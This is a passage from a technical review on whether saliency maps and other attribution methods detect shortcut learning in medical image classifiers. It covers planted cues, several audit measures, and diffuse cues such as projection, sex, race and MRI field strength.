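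Training 19 more networks takes a lot of computation, and anyone able to do it can also test the cue directly by swapping markers on a few dozen films and recording the log odds, which requires only the original model. Comparing maps is mainly useful when the suspected cue cannot be edited cleanly, for example when it is the border of the heart.

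## Planting a known shortcut to measure how often maps find it

We can't learn how often saliency maps are right about shortcuts from ordinary classifiers, because nobody knows for certain which cues those classifiers use. Comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines of the disease doesn't tell us either. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, trained a DenseNet-121 to detect atelectasis, then fine-tuned one copy to move its Grad-CAM maps into the radiologists' outlines and another to move them out. The maps hit the outline in 11% of cases for the original model, 58% for the first copy and 3% for the second, although all three models had an AUROC of 0.83 or 0.84. The attribution method was the same each time, so the scores mostly reflected the models.

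To test an explanation method, researchers need a model whose correct explanation they already know. They can make one by planting a shortcut, an artificial cue added to the training images of one class.

### Making a model with a known shortcut

In their 2022 study of unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag with the letters "MGH" onto the hand radiographs of children in the pre-puberty class, one of five age classes, and trained networks to predict the class. They planted a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background in the same way. They repeated the work on knee radiographs graded for arthritis and on photographs of ten dog breeds. They used a six-layer network and a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and trained five copies for each condition.

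A network may not learn the planted cue, so the next step is to check whether it did. Adebayo and colleagues added the cue to images that lacked it. They classed a model as reliant on the cue if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the cue's class, and as normal if, for each cue, fewer than 10% did.

The study excluded models between the two thresholds, although many real classifiers may fall there. Counting switches also misses large effects that don't change the predicted class, as in the COVID-19 marker swap, so the change in log odds is worth recording too.

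To check whether a model relies on a planted cue, Boland and colleagues pair the cue with one diagnosis in the training images but make it equally common in both classes in the test images. A model that relies on the cue does worse on the test images. Their cues for chest radiographs and skin images include faint noise over the whole image, a square in a fixed place, and a square that moves from image to image. The moving square is useful because a network can't learn it from one corner of the image.

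Some cues, such as the view of the chest, can't be pasted into an image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) instead uses an image generator to change the view in each test image. The experiment trained a model at each of ten simulated levels of correlation between view and pleural effusion. Changing the view altered the effusion prediction for 11% of images when there was no correlation and for 47% at the strongest correlation. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it gave little indication of the growing reliance on view. Fixed thresholds can also mislead, since a cut-off of 10% would have rejected even the unbiased model.

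Once it is certain that the model relies on the planted shortcut, the researcher computes maps and scores them against the known answer. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for a fair test. The test should leave the model unchanged, use images similar to the model's training images, have a correct answer that anyone can verify, and use a score that changes when the map does.

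A planted tag meets the second condition for the reliant model, which was trained on thousands of tagged images. A normal model is trained only on unaltered images, so its map may highlight the tag simply because the tag is unfamiliar. This may have happened in the watermark study by Clark and colleagues.

### Results for the hospital tag

Adebayo and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests. They counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their three measures are useful for different practical questions.

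*Known-cue detection* measures how closely the reliant model's map of a tagged image matches an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that someone who suspects the model relies on the tag can use the map to confirm it.

The *false alarm* measure compares the normal model's and the reliant model's maps of the same tagged image. A high value means the map would look much the same if the model ignored the tag. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map instead.

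The *cause for concern* measure compares the two models' maps of images without the tag. A high value means the maps of these images do not reveal the shortcut.

The table shows the results for the tag on hand radiographs.

| Method | Known-cue detection | False alarm (ideal map) | False alarm (reliant model's map) | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
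| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, guided backpropagation most clearly. Comparing the first two columns is more informative, because both measure similarity to the same ideal map. With plain gradients, the score was 0.65 for models that used the tag and 0.56 for models that did not. A difference that small is little help to an auditor trying to judge from one map with a bright tag whether the model used it.

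The gap was sometimes even smaller on the other images. For knees, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for the reliant models and 0.48 for the normal ones. For dogs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal map better for the normal models (0.76) than for the reliant ones (0.71). Integrated Gradients had the widest gap on hands, 0.21, but its gap was only 0.06 on knees and 0.02 on dogs.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. On hand radiographs, known-cue detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, depending on the method, while the false alarm measure stayed near 0.5. The size of this drop is uncertain because another table in the study's appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

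### Images without the tag

Suppose a hospital buys a bone-age model that relies on the MGH tag and checks it on its own radiographs. None of them carries the tag, so no map can highlight it. The maps can help only if the shortcut also changes how the model processes untagged images and someone notices the change.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no such warning. Guided backpropagation clearly gave none, because its maps for the reliant and normal models were very similar. The other three methods' maps did differ between the two models, with similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' scale. But Arun and colleagues found that maps can differ this much between two trained copies of the same network. The hospital in the example also has only one model, so it has nothing to compare its maps with.

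The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an experiment in which maps often pointed to a shortcut's usual location even when the image did not contain it. A model learned to rely on a 5-by-5-pixel marker that was always in the top left corner. On images with the marker, the brightest point of the map fell on it 96% of the time for a basic saliency map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the marker, the brightest point fell in the same corner 56% of the time for the saliency map and 92% for Grad-CAM.

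The saliency map's result is unsurprising, since a gradient can be large where a cue is missing. The Grad-CAM result is harder to explain, but a network that has learned to use a cue in one corner may also use the cue's absence. A bright spot of this size could easily have little effect on an SSIM score averaged over a whole radiograph, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. If many maps highlight the same empty place, they may therefore alert an auditor to a shortcut. This sign will probably disappear if the cue's position varies, as it does with real laterality markers.

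### A test with 200 users

Similarity scores don't measure how people interpret the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants assessed a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

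Participants saw the model's predictions alone, with SmoothGrad maps, or with one of two other explanations. One of these, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Reliant model, no hint | Reliant model, hint |
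|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the model that relied on the shortcut without a hint, and only the TCAV group rejected it with one. TCAV had an advantage because it tests concepts that someone has already named, so the shortcut can appear by name in the results.

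The maps were of some use. Without a hint, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the reliant model a median of 3, while people who saw only predictions gave it 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who is undecided about a defective model may still let it through. One-point differences also call for caution, because among people who had the hint but no explanation, the reliant model got a higher median than the normal one.

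The hint did not improve the SmoothGrad group's rating of the reliant model. This is surprising because the similarity scores suggest that maps are most useful to people who know what to look for. The hint may have been too vague, or the maps too hard to read. Most people also find dog breeds easier than radiographs, and clinicians may react differently to maps of images they read every day.

### Three cues on chest radiographs

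Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on radiographs from CheXpert, a large public collection. They planted one of three cues: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the lower part of the image. The cue appeared on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with cardiomegaly and on none of the others. The test images had the same proportions, so the AUROC rose as the cue became more common, approaching 1 at 100%.

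The main score, confounder sensitivity, counts how much of the cue the map highlights:

CS = (cue pixels among the map's highest-scoring 10%) / (all cue pixels)

A map of random numbers would score about 0.1, and one that highlights the whole cue would score 1. The score doesn't penalise highlights elsewhere, because the model may also be using the heart. Sun and colleagues also measured the correlation between maps of the same image with and without the cue. This correlation should be low if the cue changed the prediction. They computed both scores only on images where adding or removing the cue flipped the prediction, with up to 100 images per test.

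They applied five attribution methods to a ResNet-50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates altered versions of the image. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both scores. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but not on the vertical lines. In the examples with lines, only Attri-Net highlighted them in a way a person could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation highlighted the cue about as strongly whether or not the model had learned it.

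SHAP's uneven results probably come from the shape of its regions. It scores whole superpixels, and one superpixel can cover a small tag completely. A thin line runs through many superpixels and fills only a small part of each, so hiding one superpixel removes mostly anatomy. Many real cues, including wires, drains and the edges of the exposed area, are long and thin. An auditor who uses SHAP for these should draw the regions by hand.

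The test is less suited to measuring false alarms. Sun and colleagues expected a score of 0 from the models trained without the cue, but even for these models they counted only images where adding the cue flipped the prediction. The cue affected the model on those images, so a correct map should highlight at least part of it. Measuring false alarms would require images where the cue is present but removing it doesn't change the prediction.

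### A classifier that produces its own map

An attribution method explains a finished model from the outside. Attri-Net instead makes the map first and bases its prediction on the map alone. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, describe the design in detail. For each diagnosis c, a generator network creates a map M_c(x) of the changes that would make the image look free of the disease:

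x̂ = x + M_c(x)

A second network tries to distinguish these altered images from real images without the disease, which pushes the generator to remove all signs of it. A penalty on the size of the changes keeps the map sparse. The map is then shrunk, and a logistic regression turns its values mⱼ into the log odds:

z = b + Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ

Each product wⱼmⱼ is the exact contribution of one part of the map, so the products add up to the prediction. If a hospital tag is common in images of patients with the disease and absent from the others, the generator has to remove it to produce a convincing disease-free image, so the tag appears in the map. Attri-Net performed about as well as a ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.873 against 0.875 on CheXpert and 0.779 against 0.778 on the NIH radiographs.

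Attri-Net also learns an average map for each class, which describes the model as a whole instead of its prediction for one patient. Sun and colleagues planted a tag reading "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the cardiomegaly images, and the text was clearly legible in the average map for cardiomegaly. The top 10% of that map's pixels covered 74.7% of the tag. Faint traces of the text also appeared in the average map for edema, although the researchers had not planted it there. They suggest that this happened because the two conditions are associated. An auditor could notice the tag in such a map without knowing about it in advance.

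Even so, the map does not fully explain the model's reasoning. The logistic regression receives only the map, but the generator receives the entire image. In principle, the generator could detect a tag in the corner and respond by changing the heart more strongly, so the map would highlight the heart because of the tag. The training penalties make this less likely but do not rule it out.

The researchers also trained a version of the model with a penalty for highlighting anything outside the centre of the image. The tag's coverage in the average map fell from 74.7% to 0.2%, which they took as a sign that the model depended less on the tag. This is weak evidence because the penalty acts directly on the map, and Baniecki and colleagues showed that training can move a map almost anywhere with little change in AUROC. Adding the tag to new images and recording the change in log odds would better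 test whether the shortcut is gone.

Attri-Net is also of limited use to an auditor who receives a finished classifier. Training an Attri-Net on the same data can reveal which shortcuts the data contain, but the finished classifier may have learned different ones.

### Reading the maps with a second classifier

Cardozo and colleagues suspected that the pessimistic results were due more to the measures than to the maps. To check the SSIM scores, they built artificial heat maps for a model with a planted stripe. The ideal maps highlighted the stripe, and the random maps were pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on known-cue detection, but the random ones still scored 0.965.

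The constant C in the SSIM formula is a likely reason, because it pushes the score towards 1 when both maps vary little. If C is 0.0009, a common default for images scaled from 0 to 1, a patch of noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 0.9 against a blank patch. But Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity of almost zero between two images of random noise, so the result seems to depend on how strong the noise is and how the maps are scaled. Their own scores on radiographs varied widely between methods and cues, which suggests that the scores were not all close to 1. Still, the fixed scale for weak, moderate and high similarity is hard to defend.

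Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a classifier that takes a heat map and predicts whether the model behind it relies on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal models. Maps from 70 models of each type served to train the classifier, and maps from the other 30 served to test it. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 means that it found nothing useful. The idea comes from information theory. For the best possible classifier, the average cross-entropy in bits is

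loss = 1 − D_JS

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of maps, which is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifier falls short of the best possible one and the loss is hard to estimate, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

On this score, the artificial random maps got 0.512 and the ideal ones got 0.823. The researchers then tested Integrated Gradients on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. They planted a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image.

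| Planted cue | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, clean images of other classes | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, clean images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The most striking results are in the columns for clean images, which contained neither the cue nor an object of the class associated with it. A person looking at the maps of the 3D shapes would see nothing unusual, yet the classifier was almost always right. Learning a shortcut for one class apparently changes how a network responds to all the other classes.

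This result does not show that maps can reveal an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from the maps of 140 models, and the researchers knew which of them relied on a shortcut. All the models that did had the same planted cue. An auditor who has one model and no particular shortcut in mind has no such examples. The result would be more convincing if a classifier trained on maps from models that rely on squares and stripes could also recognise models that rely on noise. Radiographs also vary far more than computer-generated shapes, which probably makes subtle differences between maps harder to detect.

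### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they tested. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner scored maps of images that contained the cue, and they knew where it was. Under the same conditions, Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps highlighted the tag. Their negative conclusion concerns people who don't know about the cue and may have no image that contains it, which Sun and colleagues did not test.

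The methods hardly overlapped either. Guided backpropagation is the only one both teams tested, and both found that it highlights a conspicuous cue even if the model has not learned to use it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or LIME in this study, so their results are not evidence against SHAP. The chest radiograph study left out plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, so it can't show that these are worse than SHAP.

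The result also depends on the score. Suppose a model uses both a tag and the heart, and a map correctly highlights both. Its confounder sensitivity is 1, because the entire tag is among the brightest pixels, but its similarity to an ideal map that shows only the tag is much lower. Confounder sensitivity can be too generous, since a method that highlights every bright object will also score well. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a third score, the share of the strongest 10% of the map that falls inside a planted patch. If the share is measured in pixels, its maximum is low for small cues, because a tag that covers 1% of the image can fill at most a tenth of the top 10%.

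The size and shape of the cue also affect how the methods rank, as SHAP's results on tags and lines show. The blurred background on the hand radiographs had no outline for a map to highlight, and every gradient method did badly on it.

### Searching many maps at once

Software that compares many maps might find traces of a shortcut that people overlook. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the maps of one class into clusters with similar patterns. A small cluster in which the same corner is always bright may indicate a shortcut, so a person then inspects its images.

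*Ensuring medical AI safety* tests this on a melanoma classifier trained on images in which some lesions had a planted black circle around them, similar to the view through a microscope. Clustering the maps isolated the images with the circle, which always appears in the same place, but not those with rulers, a real rather than planted cue whose position varies. Clustering the relevance scores from an inner layer of the network found both, because these scores record which features the model used as well as where they were. A specialist still has to decide whether an unusual cluster reflects a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease.

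Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little training data and a planted cue that almost always matched the label. They found that it struggled with complex cues and with groups of very uneven size. This is a serious limitation because the strongest shortcuts have the fewest exceptions. If 99% of the images in a class carry the cue, the cluster without it looks unusual.

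*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into named regions, averages the saliency map within each one, and collects the results in a table. In tests on everyday photographs, the tables revealed planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. On radiographs, the software would need named regions for markers, tubes and borders, because a program that recognises only anatomy would count all of these as background.

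### Estimating error rates for an audit

An auditor can use planted shortcuts to measure how far to trust a method on a particular type of image. The auditor needs one group of models that rely on the planted cue and another group trained with the same cue spread evenly across the classes. Before looking at any maps, the auditor sets a rule for flagging them, for example that a map is suspicious if the cue's pixels score at least three times the image average. The detection rate is the share of reliant models the rule flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of the other models it flags.

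Suppose the rule flags 18 of 20 models that rely on the shortcut and 5 of 20 that don't, for a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 25%. If 30% of classifiers rely on such a cue, a suspicious map raises the probability of a shortcut from 30% to 61%, and a clean map lowers it to about 5%. These estimates are rough because there are so few models. Even if the rule flagged none of the 20 models in the second group, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 14%, because a rule with that rate would still flag none of them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

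The planted cue should resemble the suspected one in size, brightness, position and frequency. A tag on every image of a class is easy to find, and a method that finds it may still miss a marker that appears on 60% of the positive films and 40% of the negative ones. The auditor should therefore repeat the test at several cue frequencies and record the lowest at which the rule still works.

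## Why maps fail on sex, projection and scanner type

The gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested did worst on the blurred background, a planted cue with no outline. Sex, projection and scanner type are more like that background than like a hospital tag, because each alters much or all of the image. Maps fail on such cues for three reasons. First, the score may be spread so thinly that no part of the map stands out. Second, the cue may lie in the same place as the anatomy that a radiologist would examine. Third, a map shows which places affected the model's output but doesn't show which property of those places mattered.

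### A score spread over ten thousand pixels

Suppose a classifier looks at an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and computes the log odds from the mean brightness alone:

z = 100 × mean(x) − 50

An image from scanner A has a mean brightness of 0.50, so z is 0 and the predicted probability of disease is 50%. Scanner B makes every pixel brighter by 0.02, about 5 steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, which few people would notice. The mean rises to 0.52 and z to 2, so the predicted probability for the same patient is 88%.

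Each of the 10,000 pixels has a weight of 100 / 10,000 = 0.01. If the auditor uses Integrated Gradients with the scanner A image as the baseline, each pixel gets an attribution of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. In general, if a cue adds T to the log odds through n pixels that contribute equally, each pixel gets T/n. A laterality marker of 100 pixels with the same total effect gets 2 / 100 = 0.02 per pixel, so its pixels are a hundred times brighter on the map.

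| | Marker | Scanner offset |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the log odds | 2 | 2 |
| Pixels involved | 100 | 10,000 |
| Score per pixel | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Score per cell on a 7-by-7 grid | 2, if it lies in one cell | 0.04 in each of the 49 cells |

Grad-CAM's coarse grid reduces the ratio from 100 to 49, which is still far too large for both cues to be visible on one colour scale.

Real maps are also noisy. Suppose that each pixel's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.002. A marker pixel's score is then ten times the standard deviation, while the score of a pixel brightened by the scanner is only a tenth of it. If the errors are independent, their sum over all 10,000 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.002 × √10,000 = 0.2, which is a tenth of the scanner's total effect of 2. The scanner effect is therefore clear when the scores are added up, although nobody could see it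 in the map.

That calculation assumed an ideal baseline, the same patient on the other scanner, which an auditor hardly ever has. With a black baseline, a pixel of brightness 0.52 gets an attribution of 0.0052, and the scanner accounts for only 4% of it. The map is a faint copy of the radiograph, brightest at the spine, ribs and heart because they are the whitest parts of the film. An auditor could easily conclude that the model's output depends on the heart, when it depends only on how bright the film is.

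Many programs standardise each image's brightness before the network receives it, which would remove this offset. But scanners also differ in contrast, sharpness and noise, and these differences can be spread just as thinly across the image.

### The heart on an AP film

A cue concentrated in one place can also go unnoticed if disease shows up in the same place. The heart's apparent size is an example. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that the heart sits at the front of the chest. In a PA film the detector is also at the front, so the heart is close to it and appears near its true size. In an AP film the heart is farther from the detector and looks too large relative to the chest.

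X-rays spread out from a small source, so the shadow of an object is larger than the object by a factor of

M = D / (D − d)

where D is the distance from the source to the detector and d is the distance from the object to the detector. Take a patient whose heart is 13.5 cm wide and whose chest is 28 cm wide. For the PA film, let D be 180 cm, with the heart 8 cm from the detector and the widest part of the chest 12 cm from it. For a portable AP film, let D be 100 cm, with the heart at 16 cm and the chest again at 12 cm.

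Radiologists often divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and commonly consider the heart enlarged if this ratio exceeds 0.5. Suppose a cardiomegaly classifier has learned exactly this rule and computes z = 100 × (ratio − 0.5).

| Film | True heart width | Ratio on the film | Log odds | Probability of cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient, PA | 13.5 cm | 0.471 | −2.91 | 5% |
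| First patient, AP | 13.5 cm | 0.505 | 0.51 | 62% |
| Second patient, PA | 14.5 cm | 0.506 | 0.58 | 64% |

The change of projection raises the first patient's log odds by 3.4, and a map would attribute this increase to the borders of the heart and chest. It would highlight the same borders for the second patient, whose heart really is larger. Whichever attribution method is used, the two patients can't be told apart from the map alone, because the classifier responds to both in the same way.

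This classifier misjudges the heart, but another might use the heart's size as a shortcut. A pneumonia classifier could learn to associate a wide heart with AP films, and so with sicker patients. Its maps would highlight the heart border, which a clinician might accept because heart failure can resemble pneumonia. Harkness and colleagues suspected something similar in their COVID-19 models.

### How much projection predicts

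A classifier gains from recognising projection only if projection predicts the labels. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, measured this association using 67,299 PA and 44,805 AP films from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that earlier studies used. The table gives the odds ratio for each finding on AP films relative to PA films, adjusted for age and sex. The last column gives the log of that ratio.

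| Finding | Odds ratio, AP against PA | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) | 3.27 | 1.18 |
| Infiltration (a hazy shadow in the lung) | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| Pleural effusion | 1.66 | 0.51 |
| Atelectasis | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| Cardiomegaly | 1.19 | 0.17 |

If 40% of films without consolidation are AP, an odds ratio of 3.27 means that about 69% of films with consolidation are AP. Sorting films by projection alone would then give an AUROC of roughly 0.64 for consolidation, against 0.52 for cardiomegaly. A model therefore gains least from using projection to predict cardiomegaly, the one finding that AP geometry directly imitates. This may be because radiologists know that AP films enlarge the heart and allow for it in their reports, from which software extracted the labels.

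The strong association with consolidation probably has several causes. Besides being sicker, many patients who need AP films lie on their backs and breathe in less deeply, which makes shadows in the lower lungs easier to see. In this position, fluid around the lung spreads out behind it, so an effusion appears as a general haze without the usual curved upper edge. The maps of a classifier that identifies effusions correctly should therefore highlight different areas on AP and PA films, and this difference does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

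Yayan had no data on how ill the patients were and could not separate these causes. Doing so would require AP and PA films of the same people. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because many patients contributed several films. The study did not include a classifier, so it shows that projection was available as a shortcut in these data but not whether any model used it.

### A location without a property

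The third cause is that a map gives each place a single value, which can't show whether the model used that place's brightness, texture, shape, size or some other property. This would be a problem even if a cue were concentrated in one spot with no disease nearby. Grad-CAM, for example, adds the network's weighted features together in each cell of its grid. Suppose one feature responds to a wide heart and another to the grainy texture of a portable scanner. In one model, the heart feature contributes 2 to a cell and the texture feature contributes 0. In another model, the contributions are reversed. The cell scores 2 in both models, because the sum doesn't preserve which feature the score came from. Pixel-based methods have the same limitation because they produce a single number for each pixel.

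People then have to guess the property, and they may not find a plausible candidate. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* describes a network that predicts a patient's sex from the electrical trace of the heartbeat. Two practising physicians independently reviewed a sample of its heat maps, and neither could find a feature of the trace that consistently matched the highlighted parts. The maps may have correctly marked which moments in the heartbeat mattered, but what differed at those moments was still unknown.

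### Maps of networks that predict age and sex

One way to find where sex and age appear on a radiograph is to train a network to predict them and then make saliency maps of it. Yang, Pan and colleagues did this in *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* (2021), with 66,643 radiographs of 47,060 healthy adults from a hospital in Taiwan. Their age model was off by 2.1 years on average, and their sex model had an AUROC above 0.999.

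They adapted Grad-CAM to age by replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, because features that lower the estimate matter as much as those that raise it. They then stretched each film to fit a standard lung outline and averaged the maps within five-year age groups. For people in their twenties, the averages highlighted the first ribs, the upper breastbone and parts of the spine. After 40, the aortic arch and heart became prominent in the maps. This makes anatomical sense, since the aortic arch widens and hardens with age. The maps for sex highlighted the breast shadow and the lower neck, although the study doesn't show these maps.

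These results don't contradict the claim that maps fail on age and sex. The networks had no other task, and the researchers had excluded films with signs of lung disease, so the maps had little else to highlight. Like Zech and colleagues' maps of a hospital detector, these maps show where an attribute is visible, not whether a disease classifier uses it.

Attributes such as sex can also appear in the same parts of an image as disease. Radiologists look for heart failure in the heart and aorta, and breast tissue lies over the lower lungs, where pneumonia and effusions often appear. If a map of a pneumonia classifier highlights the lower lungs in women, it could reflect infection, breast tissue or both. Children's films have the same problem. The heat maps in *Predicting pediatric age from chest X-rays using deep learning* centred on the heart and the middle of the chest, with much less over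 the lungs.

How widely a cue like sex is spread across an image depends on the type of scan, so an auditor should not assume that it is always diffuse. *A convolutional neural network-based system to prevent patient misidentification in FDG-PET examinations* tested a network that recognises sex from whole-body PET scans, which show where tissue takes up a radioactive sugar. Covering the pelvis lowered the network's accuracy for women from 94% to 57%, while covering the head did not reduce accuracy. Grad-CAM usually highlighted the pelvis in women, which agreed with the masking experiment.

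### Race after filtering and occlusion

Race is harder to locate than sex, and its cue is spread widely but unevenly across the image. In Gichoya and colleagues' grid experiment, most single squares, but not all, were almost enough on their own to identify race. *Reading Race*, the 2021 preprint of the study by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, reports that networks trained only on the bottom centre square had an AUROC of just 0.60 for identifying White patients.

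The team also split the images by spatial frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, with slow waves carrying the broad shapes and fast waves the fine texture. A high-pass filter deletes the slow waves, and a low-pass filter deletes the fast ones. Gichoya and colleagues report that networks still recognised race on high-pass images that the radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. The networks also did well on low-pass images until the blurring became severe. In Banerjee and colleagues' figures, deleting any one band of frequencies left an AUROC of at least 0.82, and a narrow band of fairly fast waves alone gave 0.84.

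A saliency map can assign a score to the upper left lung, but not to the fine texture of the whole film. The researchers made Grad-CAM maps for randomly chosen cases. Five radiologists examined the maps and found no part of the anatomy that was consistently highlighted.

To test the maps another way, the team drew a rectangle around the highlighted pixels in each film, blacked it out and ran the network again. The AUROC fell from about 0.94 but was still at least 0.67, so information about race remained outside the highlighted area. This doesn't prove that the maps missed the cue, because the drop could be large and the covered areas probably did matter. The drop doesn't measure how much the highlighted pixels contributed, though, because a rectangle that encloses all of them can cover much of a film, and the network had never seen films with black boxes.

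In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) removed information about location by reducing each radiograph to the percentage of its pixels at each grey level. A model given only these percentages distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77. Networks given the full images reached 0.99, so the arrangement of the pixels improves performance considerably. But a classifier that used only the percentages would rely on a cue that has no location, so any bright spot on its saliency map would be misleading.

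Researchers disagree about which cue networks use to recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues could not explain their results by body mass index, disease or bone density, and their networks could still predict race when trained on films from a single hospital or one type of equipment. Burns and colleagues likewise kept their AUROC of 0.99 on one scanner model with the voltage and exposure held constant. By contrast, *RadDiff* (2026), which describes the differences between two sets of radiographs in words, concludes that networks recognise race largely from non-biological factors such as how staff take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, also cite evidence that the choice of view contributes a lot. The two positions may be partly compatible, since staff can position patients differently even with the same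 machine and settings. Saliency maps can't settle the question, because the scores would be scattered over the whole film under either explanation.

Sutariya and Petersen's own experiment shows why removing a region helps so little. They trained disease classifiers on whole films, on films with everything blacked out except the lungs and a margin around them, and on films cropped to a box around the lungs. They then tested how well the classifiers' internal features predicted race. On films from the hospital that supplied the training data, the AUROC for race was 0.63 or 0.64 for all three. On films from elsewhere, it fell from 0.623 to 0.566 with masking and to 0.593 with cropping. Masking also reduced the diagnostic AUROC on these films from 0.742 to 0.696. The race figures measure how well the features encode race, not whether the diagnoses depended on it.

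### MRI field strength

The race studies leave open whether a disease classifier would use an invisible, diffuse cue if that cue were linked to the disease label. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training networks to distinguish breast MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one. The scans came from more than 900 cancer patients at one university hospital. In the training and validation data, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The test data came from 150 randomly selected patients and did not have this link.

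| Shortcut in training and validation data | Network | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| None (400 training patients) | Vision transformer | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Field strength | ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Field strength | Vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Image upside down or not | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Image upside down or not | Vision transformer | 1.00 | 0.52 |

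The networks had learned to label 1.5-tesla images as tumours and 3-tesla images as healthy. When the team repeated the experiment ten times with different patients, validation accuracy rose to about 100% within the first few passes through the data, but test accuracy stayed near 50%. A stronger field increases the signal-to-noise ratio across the entire image. Won and colleagues show examples from both scanners and judge them visually indistinguishable, though they did not test this with radiologists.

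They computed no saliency maps, so we can only infer what one would have shown. The score would probably be scattered over the slice or concentrated where the tissue gives a strong signal. On a slice with a tumour, some of it could fall on the tumour. In any of these cases, a reader who can't distinguish the two scanners by eye would be unlikely to recognise the cue from a highlighted patch.

Anyone can see that an image is upside down, but a map might still not show that the classifier used its orientation. Won and colleagues call orientation a local feature, but it is diffuse in the terms used here, because turning an image over moves almost everything in it. A map might highlight the chest wall, for example, and the reader would still have to work out that its position mattered and its appearance didn't.

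Ethnicity and menopause had weaker effects. When Won and colleagues linked tumours to the patients' ethnicity in the same way, test accuracy was still 0.71 to 0.72, and for menopause it was 0.69 to 0.71. A conference reviewer objected that the experiments used different numbers of images, which makes these smaller drops hard to interpret. The drop to about 50% is too large for the image numbers to explain.

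### Where maps still give a hint

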